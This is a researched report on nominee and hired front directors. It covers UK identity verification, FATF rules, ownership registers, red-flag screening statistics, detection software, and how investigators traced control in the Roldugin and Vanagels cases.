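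Enforcement has been light so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports its first convictions for identity verification offences, in September 2026. A court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. Two had continued to act as directors while unverified, and the third, who had verified his own identity, had failed to stop an unverified colleague from doing the same. All were real people, and nobody accused them of fronting for anyone. A hired front who verifies on time does not commit the offence of acting while unverified.

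More serious cases take longer. In the year to March 2026, Companies House sent the Insolvency Service intelligence or referrals on 231 cases, which led to 19 investigations. The courts wound up five live companies that Companies House had referred.

The checks do not yet cover everyone behind a company. Spotlight on Corruption noted in June 2026 that the government had given no timetable for including limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors of other companies, corporate members of limited liability partnerships, or the officers of companies registered as controlling shareholders. Someone who puts a company in one of these positions adds a layer that the identity checks do not yet cover.

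Authorised agents are another weak point. They had verified 783,000 people by March 2026, about a fifth of the total. Companies House lists complicit agents among the common forms of abuse, and its published list that month showed 74 agents as suspended and 56 as ceased. Other firms have operated outside the system. The High Court shut down three connected firms that had helped register more than 11,000 UK companies, mainly for clients in China, without any money-laundering checks. A future rule will stop unsupervised firms like these from filing documents for clients.

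### Did hired directors replace invented ones?

In February 2025 Tax Policy Associates predicted that the identity checks would cause a surge in hired directors. It reasoned that most fraudulent companies at the time used fictitious directors because this was easier and cheaper, so fraudsters who could no longer invent people would pay real ones. It thought the fraudsters who already hired fronts probably did so to look more legal.

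Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live* reports what Graham Barrow, an independent investigator of company fraud, told The Times in November 2025. He said people were being paid just £500 to become a "ghost director", and that there had "already been a significant increase" in British people fronting for companies controlled from overseas. An early increase is plausible, because criminals had known for two years that the checks were coming. But the article gives no figures for the increase, and Barrow spoke just as the checks became compulsory, which was too soon to measure their effect.

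Barrow has compiled a list of companies for which the registry replaced the addresses of the company, its director and its owner with the registry's own address on the same day (Tax Policy Associates, 2025). The list helps find false addresses, but a hired director who gives a real home address may not appear on it. His claim about hired directors is therefore best treated as the impression of someone who sees a lot of fraud.

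Hired directors existed before the checks. In October 2024 Companies House wrote about "company mules", paid or otherwise complicit people whose details appear in company filings, and was particularly worried about payments to people with learning difficulties. In November 2025, the BBC's *Criminal network behind UK mini-marts enables migrants to work illegally* described ghost directors who charged illegal workers up to £300 a month to register shops in their own names. The BBC did its reporting before the checks became compulsory, so these directors are not evidence of a shift after that.

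Newer official documents mention hired fronts more prominently. The June 2026 progress report lists "front directors" among the common forms of abuse, and the May 2026 business plan from Companies House (2026) promises targeted action against people who hide behind them. Neither document reports how many hired fronts there are or whether the number has risen.

In the week before identity checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes of director, about 7,500 (68%) more than a year earlier. Changes to people with significant control rose by 62% that week. Over the next four and a half months, applications to close companies were 24% higher than a year before. Some of the new directors may be hired people who replaced invented ones. But honest companies also had a reason to remove directors who had left years ago or to close unused businesses, and the figures do not separate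 honest filings from dishonest ones.

There is better evidence that the checks have caught invented directors. In *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, Shareflo, which sells software for managing share records, counted 52,397 active private companies that were late with their confirmation statements on 1 September 2026 but had not been similarly late a year before. By 19 September, 13,401 of these had caught up. In another 5,321, every director had verified their identity elsewhere. The remaining 33,675 companies each had at least one director with no sign of verification.

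The number of companies between one and twelve months late had risen by 138.5% in a year, while shorter delays rose only modestly and very long ones hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if some companies could not file because their directors did not exist. Still, 33,675 is a high estimate of how many companies have fictitious directors. A quarter of the late companies caught up in under three weeks, so many were probably just disorganised. Some directors with only one company may also have passed the check without it yet appearing on the public register, which shows a verification only after the person links it to an appointment.

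This method cannot find fraudsters who, as Tax Policy Associates predicted, replaced an invented director with a paid one. Their companies can file on time, which would keep them out of the 33,675. Compliance figures would therefore rise whether the checks drove fraudsters away or led them to hire real people.

Fees could help test the prediction, since a surge in demand for fronts should raise them. Emma, a recruit to the mini umbrella fraud, was paid £25 per company, a twentieth of the fee Barrow reported. But the two jobs may have involved different work, and no one has published fees for the same job before and after the checks.

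Even £500 would not have stopped that fraud, since it is only an eighth of the tax allowance that each company could claim. It would matter more to someone who runs small scams through companies that last a few weeks. The personal code may also raise costs by making it easier to link all of one person's appointments, which the registry's website has often listed as if they belonged to several people. Organisers who want to avoid attention would then need to recruit more people and give each of them fewer companies. Linking appointments is probably the most useful thing the checks do against hired fronts, but it makes fronts more expensive without making any single one easier to recognise.

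### Disclose, license or prohibit

The UK checks do not ask directors whether they are acting for somebody else. FATF's Recommendation 24, as revised in March 2022, deals with that question directly. CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 24, Part 4* (2024), a note by FATF's Caribbean partner body that the Nevis regulator also published, sets out the options:

- Disclosure: nominees tell the company and the registry that they are nominees and who their nominator is. The public must be able to see that someone is a nominee, for example from an asterisk beside the name. The nominator's name has to be on file, though not necessarily public.
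- Licensing: only licensed people may act as nominees. They must know which human being they ultimately act for and tell the authorities on request. Professionals who already hold a suitable licence do not need another.
- Prohibition: the country bans nominee directors or shareholders and enforces the ban.

FATF introduces the list with "for example", so its wording is less strict than it sounds, but CFATF tells its members that they must use at least one of the options and may combine them. Assessors have only just begun to grade countries under the revised standard. The first Caribbean report was due in November 2026 and the UK will be assessed in 2027, so there is little evidence yet on which option works best.

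Disclosure and licensing rules suit formal nominees, but a straw owner who lies about owning the shares won't declare that they are a nominee either. CFATF acknowledges this and advises countries to put more weight on punishing false declarations of ownership. That gives investigators a simpler offence to prove, but they still have to find the principal first.

The Tax Justice Network thinks FATF should have gone further. It wants countries to ban nominees who act for another individual, except directors whom investors openly appoint, with criminal penalties for both the nominee and the person they act for. It also objects to exempting small holdings from the rules. In its example, John owns half a company through five nominees with 10% each. If nominees below a 25% threshold need not disclose anything, officials will see five minor shareholders and never learn about John.

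Its boldest proposal is to make the register decisive, so that the law treats a hidden nominee as the absolute owner of the shares. The nominee could then keep them, so few principals would risk using one.

Both ideas face reasonable objections. CFATF points out that officials would still have to detect straw owners under a ban. A ban is also unlikely to deter someone who already breaks the law by hiding stolen money. A country that requires a resident director, as Singapore does, would have to change that rule or shut out many foreign founders.

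A rule that made the registered owner the only legal owner would mostly deter hidden owners who could otherwise enforce a trust deed in court, which criminals usually can't do. Taken literally, the rule would also help sanctioned people. If an oligarch's shares were registered to a cousin, the oligarch's lawyers could argue that the cousin owned them outright and that OFAC had nothing to block. The rule would need an exception for governments and creditors, and perhaps for victims of fraud.

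Disclosure seems the better starting point for formal nominees, with licences for those who act as nominees for a living. It puts almost no burden on an honest investor's representative, and it makes it an offence for a professional nominee not to disclose. For straw owners, the choice between the options matters much less than whether anybody checks what they declare.

### Ownership registers in the EU and the United States

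A register can also expose a front if outsiders recognise that the named owner is unlikely to be the real one. That depends on who has to report and who can see the register.

| | Companies that report their owners | Who can see the information |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Most companies | Anyone |
| EU | Most companies | Authorities, banks and similar businesses, and people with a legitimate interest |
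| US, under the March 2025 rule | Only foreign companies registered to do business there | Authorities, and banks in some circumstances |

EU law used to give the general public access to these registers. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that rule as a disproportionate interference with owners' privacy, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access within days. As the Tax Justice Network notes, the court accepted that journalists, civil society organisations and people doing business with a company have a legitimate interest in its ownership. A directive adopted in 2024 built on this by requiring member states to give these people access by July 2026.

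Under the directive, a reporter may have to apply and show why they need the information, whereas anyone can search the UK register anonymously and for free. The restriction protects owners who have good reasons for privacy, but it also means fewer people will spot a neighbour or former colleague listed as the owner of a company they could not possibly own.

The United States has gone further in the same direction. Under a law passed in 2021, about 32 million companies were to report their owners to FinCEN, though not to the public. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but could leave out any American owners.

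The exemption covers the companies that American providers were so willing to sell anonymously in the experiments by Findley and colleagues. It may also reduce the demand for hired fronts, because a foreigner who forms a company in Wyoming does not have to file a federal ownership report and so does not need a straw owner to name in it, though he or she may still want a front to satisfy the bank. A fall in the number of American fronts after March 2025 could therefore mean that hiding ownership had become easier.

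## Which warning signs reveal a nominee, and how reliable are they?

Most company registers do not show whether a director takes orders from someone else, even if the director has proved their identity. Banks and investigators therefore look for indirect signs, known as red flags. The best-known official list is an annex to the FATF and Egmont Group's 2018 study of 106 concealment cases. The list has 27 numbered entries, some with more than a dozen parts.

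Because the study included no innocent cases, we can't tell from the list how often honest companies raise the same flags. Many entries also require the reader to make the difficult judgment of whether something happened "without sufficient explanation". Some cover a lot of ordinary business. For example, one entry covers companies that make many payments to a few recipients, and the next covers those that make a few large payments to a few recipients.

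### What the flags detect

Some flags concern a person who does not fit the role. These include directors whom nobody can contact, people who own many companies but know little about business, and relatives who are listed as owners but don't help run the firm. A real owner can usually explain what the company does and how they paid for it. The driver near Moscow could not have answered any questions about Tormex. But a widow who has just inherited her husband's firm might struggle too, and nobody expects a passive investor to know the details. Implausible ages are another flag. The data company Moody's, in *Looking inside the shell*, reports thousands of directors who are apparently newborn babies or older than anyone who has ever lived. Some may be invented, but a clerk who mistypes a year of birth can produce the same record.

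Another warning sign is a company that doesn't match its stated business. It may have no staff, pay no tax, use a post office box, or do nothing for years and then suddenly move large sums. Real trade normally leaves traces such as wages and rent. Moody's found a Chinese clothing manufacturer with more than $2 billion in revenue and one employee. That could be a front, a typing error or a group that employs its workers through another company. Holding companies often have no staff. A Gmail address is also on the official list of warning signs, but plenty of honest builders use one. These signs indicate a shell company rather than a nominee, and a shell company's owner may be named openly. They can also miss a nominee such as Neville Taylor, who took over companies that had done real business.

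A director or address shared with many other companies is a warning sign, because people who supply nominees work in bulk and reuse both. Moody's found a firm that had registered more than 10,000 companies within nine days with the same director and address. The George Herald's *61 000 shell companies registered at one Pretoria address* (2024) describes a similar cluster in South Africa. But lawful providers also work in bulk. One agent in Delaware says it has represented more than 300,000 companies, according to ICIJ's *The gatekeepers who help open America to oligarchs and scammers*. Family businesses share directors too. *Who Sits Where?* (Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri, 2026) presents software that maps shared directors in India, where extended families run large groups of companies and the overlaps are hard to trace by hand.

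The most telling flags concern money that bypasses the registered owner, because a principal who does not benefit from a company has little reason to hire a nominee. The official list includes an account signatory with no declared stake, a company account that pays for personal purchases, an unexplained power of attorney, and private loans without collateral or regular interest. The loan from Suleiman Kerimov's niece to a week-old company would have raised the last of these flags. Each can have an innocent explanation. For example, finance managers sign for companies they do not own, and parents lend to their children on easy terms. A bigger difficulty is that banks can see only the accounts they hold, while the public cannot see any.

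### Moody's screening of 472 million companies

In November 2023 Moody's searched a database of about 472 million companies (Fortune, 2024) for seven flags: directors with unusually many posts, mass registration, mismatched jurisdictions, circular ownership, implausible ages, dormancy and odd finances. About 19 million companies had one flag and more than 900,000 had two or more. Together they are the "nearly 20 million" in news reports, or about 4% of the database. Only 162 companies had four flags, six had five, and none had more.

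Moody's warns that even two flags do not mean a company is a shell or has broken the law. Its brochure advertising the screening tool does not report how many flagged companies turned out to be shells or how many had nominees, so the tool's error rate is unknown.

A second flag does not always add much evidence, because the same activity can trigger both. Roughly 480,000 companies, about half of those with several flags, were flagged for both mass registration and a director with too many posts. Someone who forms 500 companies in a week and makes the same person director of all of them will trigger both flags.

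The UK had almost 5 million flags, more than any other country. WealthBriefingAsia reports that 3.51 million of them were for directors with unusually many posts. Moody's must have counted far more British companies than the 5.5 million on the register, presumably because its data include dissolved ones. Otherwise, the UK's rate of flagged companies would be higher than Panama's, which Moody's gives as the highest of any country, at about 47%.

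### Companies with no UK director

A simpler warning sign is that no director lives in the country. Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely* (2025) took a random sample of 209,431 active companies and found that 17.8% had no UK director, which would be about 900,000 companies across the whole register. Companies without a UK director were 17 times more likely than others to show signs of fraud (about 14 to 20 times, allowing for sampling error).

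"Signs of fraud" here meant only that Companies House had replaced the address of the company or one of its directors with the registry's own default address. It does this when someone complains that a company is using their address without permission. It had done so for 1.2% of the 900,000 companies with no UK director and 0.07% of the others.

Tax Policy Associates treats these figures as a lower bound, because many frauds do not involve a false address. That is reasonable for the number of frauds, but the ratio of 17 may not apply to other kinds of fraud. A UK company must have a registered office in the UK, so a foreign fraudster has to find an address there and may use a stranger's. A British fraudster can use his own. Other measures give much lower ratios:

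| Measure | No UK director | At least one UK director | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default address for the company or a director | 1.2% | 0.07% | 17 |
| Three addresses replaced on the same day (Graham Barrow's list) | 30,662 companies | 21,248 companies | more than 6, allowing for the size of each group |
| Late confirmation statement | 12.78% | 6.29% | 2 |
| Late accounts | 1.74% | 1.82% | no significant difference |

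Barrow's list also includes dissolved companies, so it covers a different population. The total of 900,000 also depends partly on how Tax Policy Associates classified directors. If a director gave the UK as their residence but had a foreign address, as 19.4% did, it counted them as foreign.

Companies with no UK director seem riskier, but this warning sign is a poor guide to hired fronts. Emma and Donna lived in Britain, so their mini umbrella companies would have seemed less risky until directors in the Philippines replaced them. Tax Policy Associates wants every company to have either a UK director or a regulated UK agent who is responsible for its filings. As one reader objected, fraudsters could get round such a rule by recruiting on Facebook.

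### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose that 1% of the 5.5 million companies on the UK register have a hired front, and that a warning sign correctly flags 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These percentages are assumed, since nobody knows the real ones.

- Fronted companies: 5,500,000 × 0.01 = 55,000
- True alerts: 55,000 × 0.60 = 33,000
- False alerts: 5,445,000 × 0.05 = 272,250
- Share of alerts that are right: 33,000 ÷ (33,000 + 272,250) = 10.8%

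A fronted company is 12 times as likely as an honest one to raise this flag, but only about 11% of the flagged companies are fronted. Honest companies outnumber fronted ones 99 to 1, so most flagged companies are honest even though the flag's error rate among honest companies is small. The flag also misses 22,000 fronted companies.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Alerts that are right | Fronts caught |
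|---|---|---|
| As above | 11% | 60% |
| Only 0.1% of companies are fronted | 1.2% | 60% |
| The flag wrongly marks 1% of honest companies | 38% | 60% |
| A company must raise two such flags, which are independent | 59% | 36% |

Requiring two flags instead of one greatly reduces false alarms if the flags are independent, but it also misses more fronts. The reduction would be smaller for the two flags that Moody's most often found together.

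A flag that is right 11% of the time would help an investigator decide which files to open, because picking companies at random would find a front only 1% of the time. But a bank that closed every flagged account would cut off about eight honest customers for each front.

### Detection by software

Software can combine many weak signs and follow links that a person would miss. To train or test it, researchers need labelled cases, where someone already knows whether a person is a nominee. Such labels are rare for hidden nominees, so most studies use a substitute.

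In the Netherlands it is illegal to provide nominee directors to clients without a licence. In *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021) looked for unlicensed nominees by comparing directors with 909 licensed providers and their staff. They used 48 measures, such as how many companies shared an address and how many had foreign owners, and found 2,944 candidates who resembled the licensed group. They checked 100 by hand and judged 11 to be probable unlicensed nominees, but no regulator confirmed this. They had used broad criteria to avoid missing people, and stricter criteria should have produced a smaller share of false matches.

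*BiRank vs PageRank* (Göschlberger and Deliu, 2022) describes an Austrian project that ranked companies by their links, through shared managers, to non-compliant companies. It started with companies that tax audits or the finance ministry's statistical models had marked as non-compliant. A program passed part of each company's risk score to its managers, then to the other companies they had managed, and repeated this until the scores settled. It ignored a company's own record when ranking it. The table gives the results for the 20,000 highest-ranked of about 96,000 companies whose records were known.

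Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, measured how opaque each company's ownership was by looking for unusually long ownership chains, links to blacklisted countries, and trusts or similar bodies at the top. They labelled companies as bad using lists of sanctions and law enforcement actions. They acknowledge that mining, oil and drug companies often have long chains for ordinary business reasons.

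*A machine learning approach* (Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi, 2024), a paper for Italy's financial intelligence unit, uses balance sheets to find firms linked to organised crime.

| Study | Target | Missed | Honest firms wrongly marked | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues | Unlicensed nominees | not known | not given | 11% |
| Göschlberger and Deliu | Tax non-compliance | 17% | 18% | 16% |
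| Jofre and colleagues | Sanctioned companies | 17% | 13% | 87% in a balanced test |
| Cariello and colleagues | Organised crime | 19% | 10% | not given |

The 87% is a misleading guide to how the model would perform in practice. Only 117 of the 3.06 million companies in the data were under sanctions, and a model trained on such data can score well by labelling every company unsanctioned. Jofre and colleagues therefore built a sample in which half the companies were sanctioned, partly by copying those 117. At the same error rates, the model would flag about 97 sanctioned companies in the full data and about 390,000 others, so roughly one alert in 4,000 would be correct. Copies of the same company may also have ended up in both the training and test data, which would make the measured error rates too low.

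The labels had problems too. According to the commercial database used for them, half of British companies had an owner with an enforcement record, and the model was barely better than chance at identifying those companies. The later version, *Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024), covers eight countries and just over 2.6 million firms, which is the original data without the UK.

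Leaked files have better labels because some of them name the hidden owner. In *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, Bingham (2026) removed 84,172 known links between companies and their beneficial owners from the ICIJ's combined leaks and tested whether software could restore them. The software had to rank the true owner above a decoy, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. In a fifth of cases, the owner had no other link in the data, and the software scored exactly 50%. Bingham proves that no method based only on the pattern of links can do better in these cases, because it cannot distinguish between two people with no links. The score rose to 56% for owners with one other link and to 95.5% for those with more than 40, but only 176 of the removed links involved people that well connected.

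Bingham also shows that a test can easily exaggerate success. One score rose from 58% to 98.5% when the decoys came from the company's own address, because the real owner was usually registered somewhere else and the program learned to pick that person. Bingham recommends looking instead for the intermediaries that set companies up, since the top 1% of them account for 63% of the links between intermediaries and companies.

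Newer AI systems can search register notices as well as structured data, but they miss some information. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes one built for Swiss notices. Of the additional companies it extracted from the text, 93% were correct, but it found only 65% of those mentioned, so it could miss a company that connects two others.

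### A first-time nominee with one company

Moody's bases its directorship flag on how many posts a person holds or has held, and on their ties to inactive companies. A first-time nominee director has one post, as do many honest directors. The UK's personal codes make such counts more accurate, but an accurate count still can't distinguish that nominee from an honest director with one post.

Most of the software is likely to miss nominees who have few companies. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues left out everyone with one or two posts, about 97% of Dutch directors, because they could not tell a nominee with one company from a freelancer. They estimated by extrapolation that this group included 820 to 1,645 unlicensed nominees, compared with about 400 among directors with three or more companies. The Austrian program skipped companies in small clusters, which removed more than half of the companies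 in its network. A new director would also have had no past companies to give them a bad score.

A straw owner can make a company look safer. If a local man with no record claims to own all the shares directly, the company appears to have no ownership chain, foreign owner or trust, so it gets the lowest risk score on all three measures that Jofre and colleagues used.

Spreading companies among many people need not be expensive. At the £500 that Barrow reported for a ghost director, 400 separate fronts would cost £200,000, less than Atherton paid Neville Taylor. But the organiser would have to find 400 people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.

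Organisers who recruit on that scale still tend to reuse addresses, agents and routines. One warning sign on the official list is the early replacement of directors, as in the mini umbrella fraud, and it works even if each person has only one company.

Financial records can also help, because changing the director does not change a company's accounts or customers. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (Gershenson, Iñiguez and Pineda, 2021) describes software trained on almost 10,000 known issuers of fake invoices. The software searched invoices among about 80 million taxpayers for others with similar trading patterns. A tax authority with invoice data can do this from a company's first months of trading. Anyone who relies on published accounts may have to wait much longer, since a new private company in the UK has up to 21 months to file its first accounts.

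## How do journalists and investigators prove who controls a company behind a nominee?

Investigators can use warning signs to decide which company to look at, but not to establish who runs it. Proof of control usually comes from private documents that show who gives the nominee orders and where the money goes. Journalists mostly get these documents from leaks, while prosecutors can demand them.

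### The traces a principal leaves

Controlling a company through a nominee involves doing certain things, and most of them leave a record.

| Trace | Where investigators find it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Emails and faxes to the nominee or the company service provider | An adviser is passing on routine paperwork |
| Payments | Bank statements | A real debt or sale |
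| Use of the asset | Travel records, repair orders | The owner lent it or rented it out |
| Power of attorney | The bank's account file | A manager needs it to run the business |
| Loans that nobody repays | Loan agreements and later changes to them | A generous lender or a failed business |
| The right to replace the nominee | Undated resignation letters, sudden changes of owner or director | Shareholders can dismiss any director |

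Several pieces of evidence that point to the same person are hard to dismiss, even if each proves little alone. In the case of the yacht Amadea, the judge relied on a combination of payments, use of the yacht and an email about "the Principal". The right to replace the nominee is probably the strongest evidence, because even when the company runs without the principal's involvement, the principal needs that right to stop the nominee from keeping the company.

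A principal who leaves no traces has also given up control. If the principal cannot instruct the nominee, dismiss the nominee or get at the money, the nominee effectively owns the company. But investigators may miss traces that exist. The principal may give orders only in conversation, or the nominee may be a son who knows what his father wants without being told. ICIJ's *All Putin's Men* (2016) reports that even in private, Vladimir Putin's closest associates use a pseudonym for him when they discuss his finances, or gesture to the heavens.

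### How reporters work through a leak

A leak arrives as a mass of emails, spreadsheets and scanned contracts. Reporters turn the scans into searchable text and index everything, so that a search for a name also finds it in a scanned passport. They also need colleagues who will recognise the names. Spokane Public Radio (2016) reported that 370 journalists from over 100 news organisations worked on the Panama Papers, the files of the law firm Mossack Fonseca.

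A matching name may belong to someone else. In ICIJ's public database, the list of people linked to Latvia in one leak spells one person's first name two ways. It also includes one full name four times, and a reader can't tell from the list whether the four entries are the same man. A date of birth usually settles the question, but OCCRP found a Latvian basketball player who had the same name and date of birth as a nominee director and denied being him.

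Reporters then compare the files with public registers. OCCRP's *The Secret Caretaker* (2016), written with the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta, did this for Video International, a company that sold much of Russia's television advertising. Russia's statistics agency listed a Cypriot company, Med Media Network, as the holder of 20%. The leaked files showed that a Panamanian company owned all of Med Media, and that the cellist Sergei Roldugin owned the Panamanian company on paper. The reporters needed both sources to connect him to the 20%.

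They also look for evidence outside the leak, because a file can contain drafts and deals that never happened. The reporters showed contracts to specialists such as Mark Pieth, a law professor in Basel, who thought some of the loans had no commercial background. An expert can judge whether a deal makes business sense, but only from the documents the reporters provide. A second leak from a different source is better evidence. OCCRP's *Money for Nothing* used leaked bank records to report that two companies linked to Roldugin had received at least $69 million between 2008 and 2010.

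Finally, reporters put their findings to the people they plan to name. This gives those people a chance to correct mistakes, but it also warns them. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denounced the Roldugin articles as an attack before they appeared. Roldugin invited reporters into his dressing room after a concert, called the subject "delicate" and said he had to find out what he could say. That is an odd answer from a man asked about his own companies, although a lawyer might have advised it. He promised to talk in a few days, then stopped answering their calls.

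### What each leak could show

| Leak | Published | Records | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore Leaks | 2013 | 2.5 million | Two company service providers |
| Panama Papers | 2016 | 11.5 million | One law firm |
| Pandora Papers | 2021 | 11.9 million | 14 service providers |
| Cyprus Confidential | 2023 | 3.6 million | Six financial services firms in Cyprus |

The number of records in a leak is a poor measure of its value, since a passport scan and a long chain of emails may each count as one record. Offshore Leaks gave reporters names from the British Virgin Islands, where the public could not look up a company's owners. The Panama Papers came from one firm but included years of its internal emails, so reporters could see who had asked for what. The Pandora Papers came from more firms, which made it easier to follow a client from one firm to another.

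Cyprus Confidential was especially useful on rich Russians, many of whom held their assets through Cyprus. The BBC reported that the files linked Roman Abramovich to the 2010 sale of a stake in Video International to Roldugin and another associate of Putin.

ICIJ's newer investigations include The Coin Laundry, about cryptocurrency, and Damascus Dossier, based on files from the security services of Syria's fallen Assad government. Both appeared in late 2025, and neither centred on the client files of company service providers.

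### Sergei Roldugin and the $2 billion

Roldugin has been a friend of Putin since the 1970s and is godfather to his elder daughter. In 2014 he told the New York Times that he did not have millions. Mossack Fonseca's files named him as the owner of Sonnette Overseas in the BVI and International Media Overseas in Panama. ICIJ and its partners calculated that about $2 billion passed through the companies' wider network between 2008 and 2013.

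Most of the $2 billion went through Sandalwood Continental, whose owner on paper was Oleg Gordin, a businessman with a background in law enforcement, rather than Roldugin. Gordin also held power of attorney over some of the bank accounts of Roldugin's companies. The $2 billion is a turnover figure, so it may include the same money more than once as it moved between companies.

The files contain most of the traces in the table above. Employees of Bank Rossiya, a St Petersburg bank whose shareholders included several of Putin's friends, had the companies set up, assigned them to Roldugin and others, and sent out the papers for signature. In 2009 a manager at the bank wanted the nominee directors supplied by Mossack Fonseca to approve a $103 million loan by Sandalwood. Jürgen Mossack, a founder of the law firm, worried that it might involve "payments of questionable origin and purpose". The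 firm went ahead, for a fee of $2,030, after receiving an explanation and a promise to cover any losses.

Some of the payments are very hard to explain as business:

- In July 2007 Sonnette borrowed $6 million from a company linked to the steel billionaire Alexei Mordashov. About a month later, the lender forgave the debt in return for $1.
- In 2010 International Media Overseas agreed to buy shares in the oil company Rosneft. Mossack Fonseca received that contract and another cancelling it on the same day, and the cancellation earned Roldugin's company $750,000.
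- In 2011 International Media Overseas paid $1 for the right to collect a $200 million debt.

Sandalwood also lent money at 1% interest to the company that owned the ski resort where Putin's younger daughter held her wedding.

Roldugin seems to have been an awkward front. A Bank Rossiya manager complained to Mossack Fonseca that it was hard to arrange for him to sign documents, and someone else later replaced him as the owner of one company. Even if an owner is too busy to sign papers, his bank would not normally be the one trying to get his companies' deals done.

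All this is good evidence that Bank Rossiya ran the companies, but much weaker evidence of who ultimately benefited. Putin's name appears nowhere in the files, and ICIJ wrote only that Roldugin seemed to be a front for Putin's loyalists and "perhaps for Putin himself". Karen Dawisha, a political scientist who studied Putin's circle, thought it inconceivable that the network could have existed without his knowledge and support, which may be right but would not prove that he owned it.

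The reporters also interpreted some of the same files differently. ICIJ wrote that loans of more than $231 million from companies tied to Arkady Rotenberg, a childhood friend of Putin, appeared to have reached one company in the network. OCCRP described contracts for a $185 million loan and said it was unclear whether anyone had carried them out, because the files held no other documents about them. Bank statements could have shown whether the loans were paid, but a law firm that draws up contracts may never see the payments.

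### What the Swiss courts decided

The Panama Papers included a 2014 application to open an account at Gazprombank Switzerland, the Zurich subsidiary of a Russian bank. It stated that the owner, Roldugin, had no relation to politically exposed persons (people with important public positions), although photographs of him with Putin were easy to find. Banks must check customers with such ties more carefully.

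*Lack of due diligence in financial transactions*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, reports that the bank opened accounts for two offshore companies in May and July 2014. That September, the bank put Roldugin on its own list of politically exposed persons. In November 2015, three members of its risk committee voted to keep the accounts. One of them reported the case to the Swiss money laundering office in April 2016, after the Panama Papers appeared, and the bank closed the accounts in September.

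Prosecutors charged the three committee members and the customer's account manager with failing to take due care to identify the beneficial owner. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss court hears case of Gazprombank over alleged Putin funds*, the case concerned around CHF30 million. All four denied the charge. Three courts found them guilty but disagreed about Roldugin.

| Court | Was Roldugin the true owner? |
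|---|---|
| Zurich District Court, March 2023 | No |
| Zurich High Court, June 2024 | Not proved either way |
| Federal Supreme Court, April 2026 | Unclear, because the bankers did not check carefully |

The High Court's judgment, Obergericht des Kantons Zürich (2024), removes the names but describes what the bank knew in more detail than the leak did. Roldugin indirectly held 20% of a large Russian company, which the judges thought was probably worth well over CHF100 million. The bank recorded that he had bought the stake with loans and with income from his main activity, and was using the dividends to buy more shares. It described him as a "private businessman", but its file showed no business activity. Nobody asked who had made the loans, how large they were or whether he had repaid them. The judges noted that such loans can be a sign of a straw owner.

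Another warning was that one of the companies received dividends and passed almost all the money to another company's account in Russia within days. The report the committee approved in 2015 recorded that Roldugin was a close friend of the president and godfather to his daughter. The account manager had confirmed Roldugin's identity and obtained the standard form naming him as beneficial owner, but the court held that the bankers also had to ask whether he could plausibly own so much.

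The District Court had gone further and concluded that Roldugin could not be the true owner, mainly because he had not explained how he acquired his holdings when the bank asked him in 2016 or when he was asked again in 2022. His silence is weak evidence. He may have been hiding a principal, but he may also not have wanted to discuss his money during a scandal or, by 2022, while under sanctions. The High Court found no proof that the assets belonged to anyone else, and said that being close to Putin did not make him a front.

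The bankers argued that they should therefore be acquitted. Under an earlier Swiss ruling, a banker who records the correct owner commits no offence, even if careless. The bankers said that to prove the crime, prosecutors had to show that Roldugin was not the real owner.

The Federal Supreme Court rejected this argument, according to its press release *Mangelnde Abklärungen zur Kontenberechtigung von russischem Cellisten* (Bundesgericht, 2026). A banker still escapes punishment if the recorded owner turns out to be correct, but not if the owner remains unclear because the banker did not check carefully. This seems right. Under the bankers' reading, the bankers who asked the fewest questions would be the hardest to convict, because nobody could establish who the owner was.

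The courts established that four bankers knowingly failed to make checks that the law required, but not that the money was Putin's, that Roldugin was a front or that anyone had laundered money. The High Court reduced the fines to between CHF38,500 and CHF330,000 and suspended them for two years, so the bankers pay nothing unless they reoffend in that time.

### Erik Vanagels, director of thousands of companies

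Roldugin's name was on a few companies, but the Latvian nominee Erik Vanagels was named on so many that some investigators wondered whether he existed. British records also gave him two dates of birth. Offshore Leaks helped to settle whether he was real. In *Fraud trail leads to OAP's tiny flat*, Ungoed-Thomas, Shaw and colleagues (2013) describe a copy of his passport and a 2007 email in which a company agent wrote that two of Vanagels's companies were involved in "several thousands (mainly UK) companies".

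Their reporting led them to a modest apartment block in Riga, the last known address of a 73-year-old former factory worker. Friends and relatives said that he had poor sight, drank heavily and disappeared for weeks. The reporters thought he would have received at least £1,000 a month for the use of his name, which would be £4 a year per company if he had 3,000 companies.

Proving that Vanagels was a nominee was fairly easy, because a High Court judge in London had already described him as one in 2010, in a dispute involving the oil company Shell. Finding out who gave the orders was harder. The best clue was in documents that an agent in New Zealand sent to the company registry in October 2008, reporting that one Latvian nominee was replacing another at 18 companies. On paper, the ultimate owner of those companies was a company that Vanagels directed. OCCRP noticed that the documents still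 carried the fax header of Parex Bank in Riga, which had ordered the change.

OCCRP then looked for links between the bank and the nominees. Some nominees had worked for Parex, and several people connected with the network had played for its basketball team. The former chairman of the bank's advisory board, who had captained the team, denied any connection to the nominees. The bank's former owners did not answer questions about them.

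The fax header shows that Parex could replace the nominees, but the bank may not have owned the companies. Many of its customers in the former Soviet Union wanted offshore companies, and Re:Baltica's *A Farm of Directors* (2012) explains that the real owners bought such companies with a director already in place. Parex was probably arranging nominees for clients, and each company may have had a different principal. An investigator would need the bank's client files to identify the principals.

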